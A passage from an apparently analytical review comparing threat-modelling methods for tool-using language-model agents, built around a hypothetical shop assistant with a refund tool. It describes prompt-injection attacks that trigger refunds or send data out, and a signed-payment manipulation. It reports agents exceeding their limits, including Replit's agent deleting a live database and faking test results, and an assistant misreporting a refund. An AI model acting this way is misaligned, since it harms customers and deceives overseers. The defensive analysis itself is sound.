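2. Go through each layer's list of threats and adapt it to the system.
3. Look for threats that cross layers.
4. Rate each threat by likelihood and impact.
5. Plan how to deal with the most serious ones.
6. Put the plan into effect, keep monitoring, and update the threat model.

"Agent tool misuse", in Layer 7, describes what could go wrong with refunds more clearly than "tampering" or "elevation of privilege", but it doesn't suggest a fix. Prompt injection, an obvious cause of such misuse, isn't among the 50 threats Huang lists across the layers. It appears only in a later list of design patterns, where Huang recommends input validation and safety filters, though an attacker who keeps trying may get past both.

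Looking for threats that cross layers is more helpful. A stranger's ticket enters through the archive (Layer 2), influences the model (Layer 1), passes through the orchestrator (Layer 3) and results in a payment (Layer 7). An analyst using STRIDE per element would examine each of these steps separately. Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat, including privilege escalation and data leakage, but doesn't explain how to find the paths they take.

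*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes TITO, a program that searches source code for threats. Leath and Huang ran it on an agent with five kinds of tool, including shell commands, database queries and outbound notifications. TITO found 24 assets, such as databases and secret keys, connected by 169 data flows, and reported nine threats.

In one threat, user input reached the model unchecked. TITO traced the model's output to the tools and found no permission check, so a successful injection would give an attacker access to a shell and the database, and a channel for sending data out. Four other findings each involved data passing between two components without a check. A reviewer might have ignored any one of them, but together they meant that nothing checked the data anywhere between the user and the database.

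This demonstration is by people with a stake in MAESTRO and TITO, and the agent had no safeguards that would have made the search harder. But TITO could help the shop keep its threat model current, which is difficult with hand-drawn diagrams. It can compare two versions of the code and report only the threats that the change introduces. If a developer gave the assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses, the report would cover the threats introduced by that tool.

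The layers themselves are less dependable. In 2025 Huang put tool misuse in Layer 7 and used Layer 4 for servers. A year later, Leath and Huang put tool dispatch in Layer 3 and described Layer 4 as the place where tools act on other systems. If the shop gave each layer to a different team, it might leave nobody responsible for the refund tool.

The layers are also changing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which went out for open peer review on 22 June, has ten. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which sets out the architecture beneath it, sorts them into three groups:

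- infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (Layers 1 to 3);
- agency, environment and execution (Layers 4 to 7);
- governance and accountability (Layers 8 to 10).

The refund tool presumably belongs in the middle group. A company that had sorted its threats into seven layers would have to sort them again.

### OWASP's list for language-model applications

OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August (LLM stands for large language model). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

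1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Excessive agency is the entry most relevant to the refund tool. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The shop's tool has all three problems. It accepts any amount, although the shop could look up the price in code. It uses a key that can refund any customer's payment, and it pays out without anyone's approval.

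OWASP also applies the category "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so it covers a £340 refund for a £34 kettle whether the model misplaced a digit or followed instructions in a stranger's ticket. An analyst using STRIDE might have considered only the stranger's ticket.

OWASP's ranking combines practitioners' judgement with data on thousands of incidents. The two differ on prompt injection, which would not make the top ten by raw incident count alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it.

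Agreement is better on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. In an announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. This is a reason for the shop to limit what the refund tool can do before spending much on filtering what the model reads.

### OWASP's list and guide for agents

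OWASP has a separate top ten for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced on 9 December 2025. They attach a known incident or exploit to six of the ten categories:

| Category | Their example | What it could mean in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak | A ticket turns a question about a kettle into a search for O'Brien's address |
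| Tool misuse | Amazon Q, a coding assistant | The assistant refunds ten times the price |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None | The shop's key refunds another customer's order |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An exploit of GitHub's MCP server | The courier changes a tool description after the shop approved it |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT, an early agent | The free-form SQL tool runs a destructive command |
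| Memory and context poisoning | Google's Gemini | A saved note repeats a false refund policy |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | None | Nothing yet, since the shop has one agent |
| Cascading failures | None | One false note leads to hundreds of refunds |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | None | The assistant gives staff a convincing but false reason to approve a refund |
| Rogue agents | Replit, a coding agent | The assistant works around the 30-day rule |

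Tool misuse doesn't require an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts among the causes, along with excessive privileges and poisoned inputs.

A top ten doesn't help an analyst decide which entries apply. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer guide now at version 1.1, lists 17 threats and uses six questions to narrow them down:

1. Does the agent decide for itself which steps to take?
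2. Does it rely on stored memory?
3. Does it act through tools or other systems?
4. Does it rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services?
5. Does it need people in order to work properly?
6. Does it involve several agents?

The shop can answer no to the last question, which removes three threats. If its assistant saves no notes between chats, that removes two more and leaves 12.

In the guide, tool misuse happens while the agent stays within its authorised permissions. This is the gap in STRIDE, where each step is allowed but the sequence causes harm. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker gets a customer service agent to look up valuable customer records and then email them out. In another, a booking agent reserves 500 seats instead of one. In a third, which closely resembles the shop's case, an attacker plants false refund policies in memory that other agents share.

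The guide also describes a threat that the shop's STRIDE review missed. Suppose the shop requires staff to approve every refund over £100. An attacker could submit hundreds of plausible claims in an afternoon so that tired staff approve them without reading them. The approval step on the shop's diagram is therefore a weaker control when many requests arrive. OWASP calls this attack overwhelming the human in the loop, and suggests automating low-risk decisions so that people can concentrate on unusual ones.

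OWASP deliberately avoids tying the guide to one methodology, partly because methodologies can put newcomers off. It tells teams to choose one that suits them and mentions MAESTRO as an extension of STRIDE for agents. The shop can therefore use the guide's six questions to select threats, but would still need another method to rank them.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It grew out of a threat matrix that MITRE published with Microsoft and other companies in 2020, and MITRE has since added techniques aimed at agents. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out. Its case studies describe how attackers or researchers combined these techniques.

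An analyst could use ATLAS to describe the attack on O'Brien's address as a sequence in which the stranger's ticket poisons the agent's context and a call to the email tool then sends the address out. An attack on the refund tool would start the same way and end in a payment. The shop can imitate a documented sequence against its own assistant and see whether staff would notice it in the logs.

ATLAS has no assessment workflow (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, *STRIDE-AI*, 2026), so the analyst has to decide which entries matter. OWASP's 2026 list helps a little by mapping its ten risks to ATLAS. But ATLAS records known attacks, so the shop can't use it to anticipate one that nobody has tried, and it is little help with a model that misplaces a digit.

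### Adding a letter to STRIDE, or changing what the letters mean

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, "A", to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool calls and interference with the model's reasoning. A stranger's ticket that triggers a refund clearly belongs in this category, whereas in STRIDE it was split across spoofing, tampering and elevation of privilege. The analyst is therefore less likely to respond by strengthening passwords. But grouping all the new attacks into one category doesn't help the analyst much in choosing a better defence.

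ASTRIDE is also a program that reads a diagram and writes the threat model. Three models that can interpret images each list threats, and a fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, combines the lists. Bandara and colleagues automatically generated about 1,200 examples to train the image models and set aside a sixth of them for testing.

The ASTRIDE paper shows that one model detected only prompt injection before training, and afterwards also detected context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. However, the paper gives no accuracy figures for the test examples, so its claim that ASTRIDE is accurate rests on a handful of displayed results. It also reports signs of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones.

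Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep the six letters and give each a meaning for AI. (Mauri and Damiani used the name STRIDE-AI for a different method in 2021.) The new meanings look quite unlike what an ordinary STRIDE review found at the shop:

| Category | What STRIDE-AI looks for | What STRIDE found at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake model service that collects users' prompts | A ticket worded as a note from staff |
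| Tampering | Poisoned training data or a poisoned model | The wrong amount in a refund call |
| Repudiation | No way to trace an output to its source | O'Brien denies asking for a refund |
| Information disclosure | Private training data recovered through repeated questions | A neighbour's complaint in an answer |
| Denial of service | Inputs that make the model use excessive computing power | Hundreds of ticket searches from one message |
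| Elevation of privilege | A user gets the model to ignore its safety training | A refund on another customer's order |

The shop rents its model, so it can do little about poisoned training data. It can stop the refund tool from paying out on another customer's order, but an analyst who used only the STRIDE-AI column might overlook this threat. The new meanings work better as an addition to the original ones than as a replacement.

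The method has six phases: define the scope, list the assets, model the threats, look for vulnerabilities, attack the system and report. During threat modelling, the analyst marks "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the data flows and looks for the six threats at each boundary. The label is sensible for a model's boundary, because a control that has worked there before may still fail.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on one chatbot, which ran Llama-3-8B in a sandbox and read customers' emails. They sent 50 attack prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped emails in tags, 15% succeeded. Llama-3-8B is a small, old model, and they don't report whether an attacker who knew about the new defences could get around them.

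Their risk score multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The fixes reduced it from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium). But at a success rate of 15%, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The medium rating seems too low for a flaw that, before the fixes, had let the chatbot obey a command to grant administrator rights.

### Microsoft's guidance

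In Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, the analyst lists what needs protection before considering attacks. Besides databases and passwords, the list includes users' trust, the integrity of the instructions in a prompt and the integrity of an agent's actions. The analyst then asks what the system should never do. For example, the shop might decide that its refund tool must never refund more than the customer paid or refund the same kettle twice. An analyst can write these rules without knowing whether a hostile ticket or a confused model would break them.

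Microsoft also calls the code that assembles the prompt a "first-class security boundary". In the shop, this code is the prompt builder, the part of the orchestrator that fills the context window. An analyst would record who wrote each piece of the prompt, how the code changed it, and whether it stays for the next turn or the next chat. On a conventional diagram, all this happens inside one trusted process and might be overlooked. Microsoft's shorter practice page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, adds memory access, tool calls and the points where a person must give approval.

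The most contentious advice is about priorities. Multiplying likelihood by impact is the usual way to rank risks. STRIDE-AI uses it, as do Nagaraja and Bahsi in their healthcare study, and MAESTRO rates threats by the same two factors. Microsoft argues that multiplication doesn't work for systems on a massive scale, because a severe but unlikely failure gets a comfortingly low score. Suppose that a failure happens once in a million interactions, and that a service handles a billion interactions a day:

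```
1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 failures a day
```

This is a good argument against calling the failure unlikely, but a weaker one against multiplying. If each failure refunds £340 instead of £34, the service loses £306 each time, or £306,000 a day at 1,000 daily failures. The calculated loss is still alarming as long as the analyst counts failures per day and not per interaction.

Risk scores built from 1-to-5 scales cause more trouble. STRIDE-AI multiplies severity by likelihood, so a catastrophic failure with the lowest likelihood scores 5, which counts as low risk. A trivial failure with the highest likelihood gets the same score. The likelihood scale measures how easily an attacker could cause the failure, so it doesn't naturally fit frequent mistakes that the model makes without any attacker involved.

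The importance of a rare failure also depends on how many interactions a service handles. The shop handles 100,000 chats a month, so if each chat counts as one interaction, it would expect a one-in-a-million failure about once every ten months. It could reasonably treat that failure differently from a service with a billion interactions a day.

Microsoft suggests prioritising failures by their impact and choosing the kind of response by their likelihood. A rare but severe failure may need a person to review it, while frequent failures need automatic controls. The shop could hold unusually large refunds for staff to review and use code to cap all others at the price paid.

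This approach makes most sense for harm that money can't undo, such as giving O'Brien's address to a violent former partner. It also helps when nobody knows the likelihood, as is often the case with prompt injection. But taken literally, it would rank a severe failure expected once a century above a moderate one that happens every day. A small shop also has to decide which of several severe threats to tackle first, and likelihood is an obvious way to choose.

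### Threats without an attacker

Microsoft wants threat models to include accidents as well as attacks. Its examples are mostly about people, such as a user who relies on a wrong answer because the design makes errors hard to spot. An agent can also cause harm without anyone trying to misuse it.

According to OWASP's agent guide, Replit's coding agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to hide the failure. The guide attributes the incident to weak separation between test and live systems, tools that ran without isolation, and unvalidated prompts.

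A threat model that started from possible attackers on the agent would probably have missed this incident, because the guide's account involves no attacker. One incident is weak evidence of how often an agent would do such damage in a shop, where the tasks and tools are different. Damage there could also be much harder to notice than a missing database.

Suppose O'Brien's kettle is 45 days old and the refund tool correctly rejects the refund. To resolve the complaint, the model instead refunds a £34 toaster that O'Brien bought last week, and tells O'Brien that the kettle problem is solved. The refund passes every check because the toaster belongs to O'Brien, the order is recent and the amount matches the price. No hostile text was involved, but the shop has paid a refund that its policy forbids.

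OWASP's agent guide lists this type of behaviour as "misaligned and deceptive behaviours". It recommends human confirmation for high-risk actions, along with logging and policy restrictions. A £34 refund might never look risky enough for confirmation, so the shop needs a way to work out in advance when an ordinary refund would be wrong.

### Unsafe control actions

Safety engineers have a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed for systems such as aircraft. It treats accidents as failures of control, and these can occur even when every component works as its designers intended. The analyst:

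1. names the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them;
2. draws who controls what, including the commands and the feedback;
3. asks when each command would be unsafe;
4. works out what could cause the unsafe command.

In the shop, the model controls the refund tool by sending calls, and the tool's result is the feedback. STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

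| The command is unsafe when the controller | Example with the refund tool |
|---|---|
| Doesn't give it | The assistant tells O'Brien that the money is coming but never calls the tool |
| Gives it | The assistant refunds the toaster because the kettle is too old |
| Gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant pays before it has read the order record |
| Stops too soon or continues too long | The assistant keeps issuing partial refunds after they add up to the full price |

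A STRIDE review could easily overlook a missing refund, because nobody has broken in, altered data or gained a privilege. The partial refunds are also easy to miss if the shop's code only checks that each one is below the price.

The analyst first lists the unsafe commands, then looks for their causes. The repeated refunds might come from a stranger's ticket, a badly worded instruction or a success message that never reached the model. One check on the total refunded for each order would stop them, whichever the cause. This is the main advantage over a list of attacks, where each cause might appear as a separate threat with a separate fix.

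In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose applying STPA to agents that call tools. They use it to identify hazards and derive safety requirements, which they turn into rules about where data may flow and in what order tools may run. They also propose extending MCP with labels for each tool's capabilities, data confidentiality and trust level. Once a stranger's ticket has entered the chat, a rule for the shop might allow the email tool to write only to O'Brien. Such rules directly address sequences of steps that are each permitted but harmful in combination.

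STPA works well for the refund tool because the tool does one thing. The shop has four tools, each of which can go wrong in four ways, so the analysis starts from only 16 combinations, although each may be unsafe in several situations. A tool that controls a web browser has far too many possible commands to analyse this way.

Some unsafe commands are also hard for code to recognise. The shop can easily describe the toaster refund as wrong, but to block it, the code would have to know that O'Brien was complaining about a kettle. The shop could ask O'Brien to click on the order in question and let the assistant refund only that one. STPA doesn't reveal how an attacker might get text into the chat, so the shop would still want a diagram with trust boundaries.

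### Overlapping categories and long lists

An analyst who used all these methods would find the same threat under several names. For example, a stranger's ticket that leads to a refund could count as prompt injection or excessive agency in one OWASP list, and as goal hijack or tool misuse in the other. OWASP's agent guide acknowledges that its tool misuse entry partly overlaps with excessive agency.

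Even OWASP's documents from December 2025 classify the same incidents differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse and Replit as an example of rogue agents, while the guide puts both under supply chain attacks. In the Amazon case, someone inserted a destructive instruction into the assistant's source code, so either label is defensible. The causes the guide gives for the Replit incident, however, have little to do with the supply chain.

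A double entry does little harm if the analyst finds the right fix. It matters more if a company decides where to spend money by counting the threats or incidents in each category.

The lists are also long. MAESTRO's seven layers, OWASP's two top tens and OWASP's agent guide contain 87 entries in total, including duplicates. TITO produced 204 recommended fixes for one moderately complex agent. Leath and Huang also report that every scanned agent with tool access had critical findings. That may well be true, but a label that applies to every such agent doesn't help a company decide which one to fix first.

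TITO ranks its recommendations by how many threats each would address. Encryption and better management of secret keys ranked well, addressing nearly half of the threats it had identified. They are worth having, but they would not stop the stranger's ticket. The shop's software would decrypt the ticket before giving it to the model, and the orchestrator would use the secret key as intended to pay the refund.

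## How much do the methods find when tested?

In 2026, several groups tested threat-modelling methods on applications that use language models. Most of the methods written for AI found prompt injection, while tools based on STRIDE missed many of the threats on the testers' lists. It is still unknown whether any method finds what will later go wrong, because every test scored the results against threats or flaws chosen in advance.

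### Three methods on an email-to-report system

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller firm's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes a market report for each customer. As in the shop, text from outsiders reaches a model that also handles customer records. The system's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. They count three of the processes as model-assisted, although their analysis covers four.

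The researchers searched the academic literature in June 2025 and chose three methods, all published in 2024. One of them, AIaaS (AI-as-a-Service), comes from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework*, which Ericsson researchers wrote with AI services in 6G phone networks in mind. An analyst using this method sorts the system into data, models, environment and processes, and works through a list of STRIDE threats for each.

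ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) starts from the attacks instead. The analyst uses a fixed set of attack types for the training data, the model and its inputs to consider how someone could attack each one.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) introduces ThreatFinderAI, which adds symbols for prompts and pre-trained models to the data-flow diagram. ThreatFinderAI is the only one of the three methods with its own software, which uses MITRE ATLAS and another public catalogue to help identify threats. The analyst then examines these threats with attack graphs, which show how an attacker could get from one step to the next.

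Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the threats from each method with the 2025 edition of OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications. They judged that one risk, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, did not apply to this system. The results for the other nine were:

| OWASP risk | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
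| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

AIaaS might have scored higher if the researchers had not given credit only for clear matches. It includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change what the model does, and that is close to a description of prompt injection. The strict marking still seems fair, because an analyst who read "evasion" might well think of a doctored photograph and overlook an email containing instructions.

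All three methods missed some of the most important risks for the shop, such as excessive agency in its refund tool and improper handling of the SQL that its model writes. They did best on attacks against the model and its inputs, and were little help in finding risks in how the rest of the application uses the model's output.

The study covers only one system, though, and OWASP's list doesn't record that system's actual flaws. The firm's models write reports and don't pay out money, so there may have been little excessive agency to find. The researchers did not run ordinary STRIDE on the same diagram, so the study doesn't show whether any of the three methods improves on it. They did not consider MAESTRO, and ASTRIDE came out only after their search.

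Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest average score on all seven dimensions, including the effort needed for regular use. All three methods got their lowest scores for threats that involve people's behaviour as well as technology. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", so even a method with large gaps can be useful to a team that hasn't considered the subject. The developers wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their ticketing system.

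The developers rated the methods after reading a report of the results, without having used the methods themselves, so their scores for effort are guesses. The report also included the comparison with OWASP's list, which may have influenced their views on which method worked best.

### What a signed payment proves

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets a shopping agent buy things for a user. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. When the cart is ready, the merchant signs the checkout, and software computes a hash of it, a short string that changes if anyone alters the checkout. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate and the payment companies receive a Payment Mandate, both containing that hash, so nobody can raise the price or use the payment for a different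 cart without failing a check. Users who are present approve the finished cart, while those who want to leave approve limits beforehand, such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs a purchase within them.

The signatures protect the terms of the purchase but don't show how the agent arrived at them. In one of the paper's attacks, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that checkout may need authorization for up to $80, and the shopping agent proposes an $80 limit with no restriction on who receives the money. A second agent is supposed to object, but a recent change to its prompt has made it accept such explanations. The user sees the merchant's explanation but no warning, and approves the proposal. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

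Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to AP2 across five ways of deploying it. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one deployment and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. No complete public AP2 system existed, so they ran the attacks on one they had built.

### STRIDE-GPT against the 48 threats

A test with STRIDE-GPT checked whether a STRIDE analysis would produce the same threats as the catalogue. STRIDE-GPT gives a model a description of an application and asks it for threats in each STRIDE category. One run for each of the five deployments produced 124 threat descriptions in total. Another model, GPT-5.5, then compared every threat in the catalogue with all 124 descriptions. A full match had to cover the affected component, the failure and its effect. A partial match covered the main failure and its effect but left out or generalised some detail specific to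 AP2.

| Family of threats | What goes wrong | Full match | Partial match | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The mandate differs from what the user wanted | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Authority spoofing | AP2 credits an action to the wrong signer | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | AP2 relies on software or a counterparty that it shouldn't trust | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
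| State binding | A mandate is replayed or its conditions change | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability | The records don't show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT fully or partly matched 32 of the 48 threats, or 67%. No row described a threat that was missing from the catalogue.

STRIDE-GPT did best on authority spoofing, matching eight of nine threats, which makes sense because spoofing is STRIDE's first category. It matched only three of the seven accountability threats, although STRIDE has a category for repudiation. In one accountability threat, the signed record names an online marketplace but not the seller who set the terms. STRIDE-GPT matched six of the ten semantic manipulation threats, the family that the camera attack mostly relies on. The threat families are so small that a few different verdicts could change which ones it did best on.

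The comparison can't show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE. STRIDE-GPT was scored against the MAESTRO-based catalogue, so the catalogue scored 48 out of 48 by definition and STRIDE-GPT could at best equal it. STRIDE-GPT could have revealed a gap in the catalogue only by producing a row that matched none of its threats. With 48 threats to match and partial matches allowed, a fairly general row would probably match at least one. The absence of new threats is therefore weak evidence that the catalogue is complete.

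Some of the choices favoured STRIDE-GPT. Its input described AP2's stages and security properties in the catalogue's terms, which the researchers acknowledge may have increased agreement.

Running it only once for each deployment probably hurt its results, since a model can produce different threats each time. Four of the five runs produced exactly 24 rows, or four per STRIDE category if they were evenly spread. These runs seem to have stopped at a target length rather than because there were no more threats to find.

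The 16 misses are also less certain than the 32 matches. The researchers checked every match by hand and changed one from full to partial, but did not review the misses in the same way. Two outside security specialists concluded that all 16 missed threats were real and distinct from the matched ones, but they were not asked whether any of STRIDE-GPT's rows covered those threats. If GPT-5.5 overlooked some matches, the true figure is above 67%.

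STRIDE-GPT is also a poor substitute for a human team using STRIDE, because people can question the developers and follow up on a surprising answer. But Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which STRIDE analysis was fairly slow and human analysts, too, often overlooked threats.

STRIDE-GPT doesn't necessarily apply STRIDE alone, either. According to the program's own page, *STRIDE GPT*, since version 0.15 it can also use OWASP's lists for language models and agents, and look for design patterns inspired by MAESTRO. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.18. They kept MAESTRO's terminology out of their descriptions, but selecting "Agentic AI application" in the program adds this material. If they selected it, the 67% is even weaker evidence about STRIDE alone.

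A team could reasonably use STRIDE-GPT to draft a first list of threats, as long as the team expects to find more afterwards. Even with a good list, people can miss threats in a working system. When Aviv and colleagues built a scanner from their catalogue and ran it on their own test system, it detected 14 of the 18 threats they tested for.

### Applications with known flaws

Some applications contain deliberate flaws so that people can practise finding them. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the known flaws in two of these as a benchmark that doesn't depend on any threat-modelling method. AzureGoat has 7 known flaws, mostly in its website and cloud settings. VulnBank, a pretend bank, has 63, including 10 in an AI customer support feature much like the shop's assistant.

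Researchers compared the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram, with their own program, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5 and several threat lists, including OWASP's. An expert counted a flaw as found if at least one threat that a program listed described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Program and input | AzureGoat | VulnBank | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
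| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 | 39 of 70 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA, without extra project documents | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 | 53 of 70 (76%) |
| ThreMoLIA, with extra documents for VulnBank and two sets of results combined | 7 of 7 | 58 of 63 | 65 of 70 (93%) |

Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in the AI customer support feature, while the best versions of ThreMoLIA found them all. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), the paper that introduced the program, warns that ordinary security practices are likely to overlook threats specific to language models, and this result fits that warning. The result doesn't show that people using STRIDE would miss the flaws, because Microsoft's tool derives its threats from a fixed library. A person can apply STRIDE's "tampering" category to a chatbot even if no library mentions chatbots.

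There are also reasons to discount the 93%. ThreMoLIA had more information than Microsoft's tool, and the researchers pooled the results of three runs for each version of its input. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a program that listed every conceivable threat would get 100%. GPT-5's training data may also have included the two applications, since both are public. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise the design.

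A much broader comparison is less informative. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, with 65.3% coverage. But a model generated the original list of threats, and one specialist did the initial expert review. The scores measure whether a document addresses a threat, not whether an analyst using it would find that threat in a design. The paper also states that no framework covers the majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3% overall.

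### Predictions and later incidents

The most useful test would compare a threat model written before an application's release with what later went wrong. No published study appears to have done this for an application built on a language model. Two recent catalogues of incidents could help, but neither compares its incidents with earlier predictions.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public reports of failures, attacks and demonstrated flaws. They matched all 451 reports within the scope of OWASP's top ten for agents to at least one of its categories. However, they assigned the categories after the events and gave each report more than two on average. Some of the incidents happened before OWASP published the list in December 2025. Kumar and colleagues say that this coverage is not independent validation.

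In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the causes named in incident reports. They rebuilt 96 incidents in simulated environments and nearly always included a matching version without the blamed cause. Five recent models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent.

In one of the rebuilt incidents, Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database. In the reconstruction, the software's tests used the live site's database, so an agent that ran them to check its work wiped the real records. A careful data-flow diagram could have shown this as an arrow from the tests to the live database, but the experiment doesn't show whether a team using STRIDE or MAESTRO would have drawn that arrow or seen the danger.

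The incidents suggest that tests of threat-modelling methods focus too much on attackers. Of the 72 incidents in which Wang and colleagues found real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. In 21 of the 72, the main cause was that an agent could take a serious action without a suitable check. This is close to excessive agency, which all three methods missed in the email-to-report system. The AP2 catalogue assigns an attacker and a goal to every threat, so STRIDE-GPT's score against it is little evidence of how well the tool identifies possible accidents.

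However, the share of harm that involves no attacker differs greatly between the two catalogues. Kumar and colleagues have 81 records in which a generative AI agent acted and caused real harm, and 34 of these (42%) had no attacker, compared with 86% in the other catalogue. The two cover different years and define incidents differently. Both depend on public reports, and a company is more likely to notice a deleted database than a quiet theft of data.

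Neither catalogue is a good guide to how often a shop's assistant will go wrong, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. There is particularly little evidence on customer service. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, 67 involved coding agents and only 5 involved agents that dealt with customers.

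## Where can the trust boundary be enforced instead?

Missing checks on serious actions were a common cause of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues examined. Most designs for securing tool-using models put such checks in ordinary code. Their designers assume that hostile text or a simple mistake will sometimes steer the model, so they limit what it can do next. These checks are deterministic controls, meaning they apply the same rules whatever the model outputs. If an attacker fools the model on the two-hundredth attempt, the code still refuses the forbidden action.

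Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers a similar rule of thumb: whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

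The shop could stop every unwanted refund by removing the refund tool, so the designs differ mainly in how much useful work they still allow.

### Three rules for a diagram

An analyst can apply some rules to a data-flow diagram without testing any model. The best known comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which advises users to avoid entirely the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. This combination made EchoLeak possible. The shop's assistant has all three parts, in O'Brien's address, the strangers' tickets and the email tool.

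Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison notes that software companies have fixed nearly all the reported attacks, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Nobody can do this for users who connect tools from several companies themselves. He is also suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because that rate would be a failing grade in web security.

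The trifecta covers only stolen data. A ticket that triggers a refund steals money and sends no data anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. For example, Meta describes a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details, so the assistant asks for approval before every booking. An agent can also change configuration partway through. It might browse the internet first and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

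In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers changes as well as data theft. In a later addition, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. Suppose the shop lets a model read public product reviews and take faulty products off sale. The model handles no private data, but one hostile review could make it remove every kettle from the website. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, aimed at the worst consequences of prompt injection, and doesn't claim that it prevents an agent's own mistakes.

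David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. With P(token) and P(author) as before, the model keeps only what they have in common:

```
P(model) = P(token) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ P(author 2) ∩ ...
```

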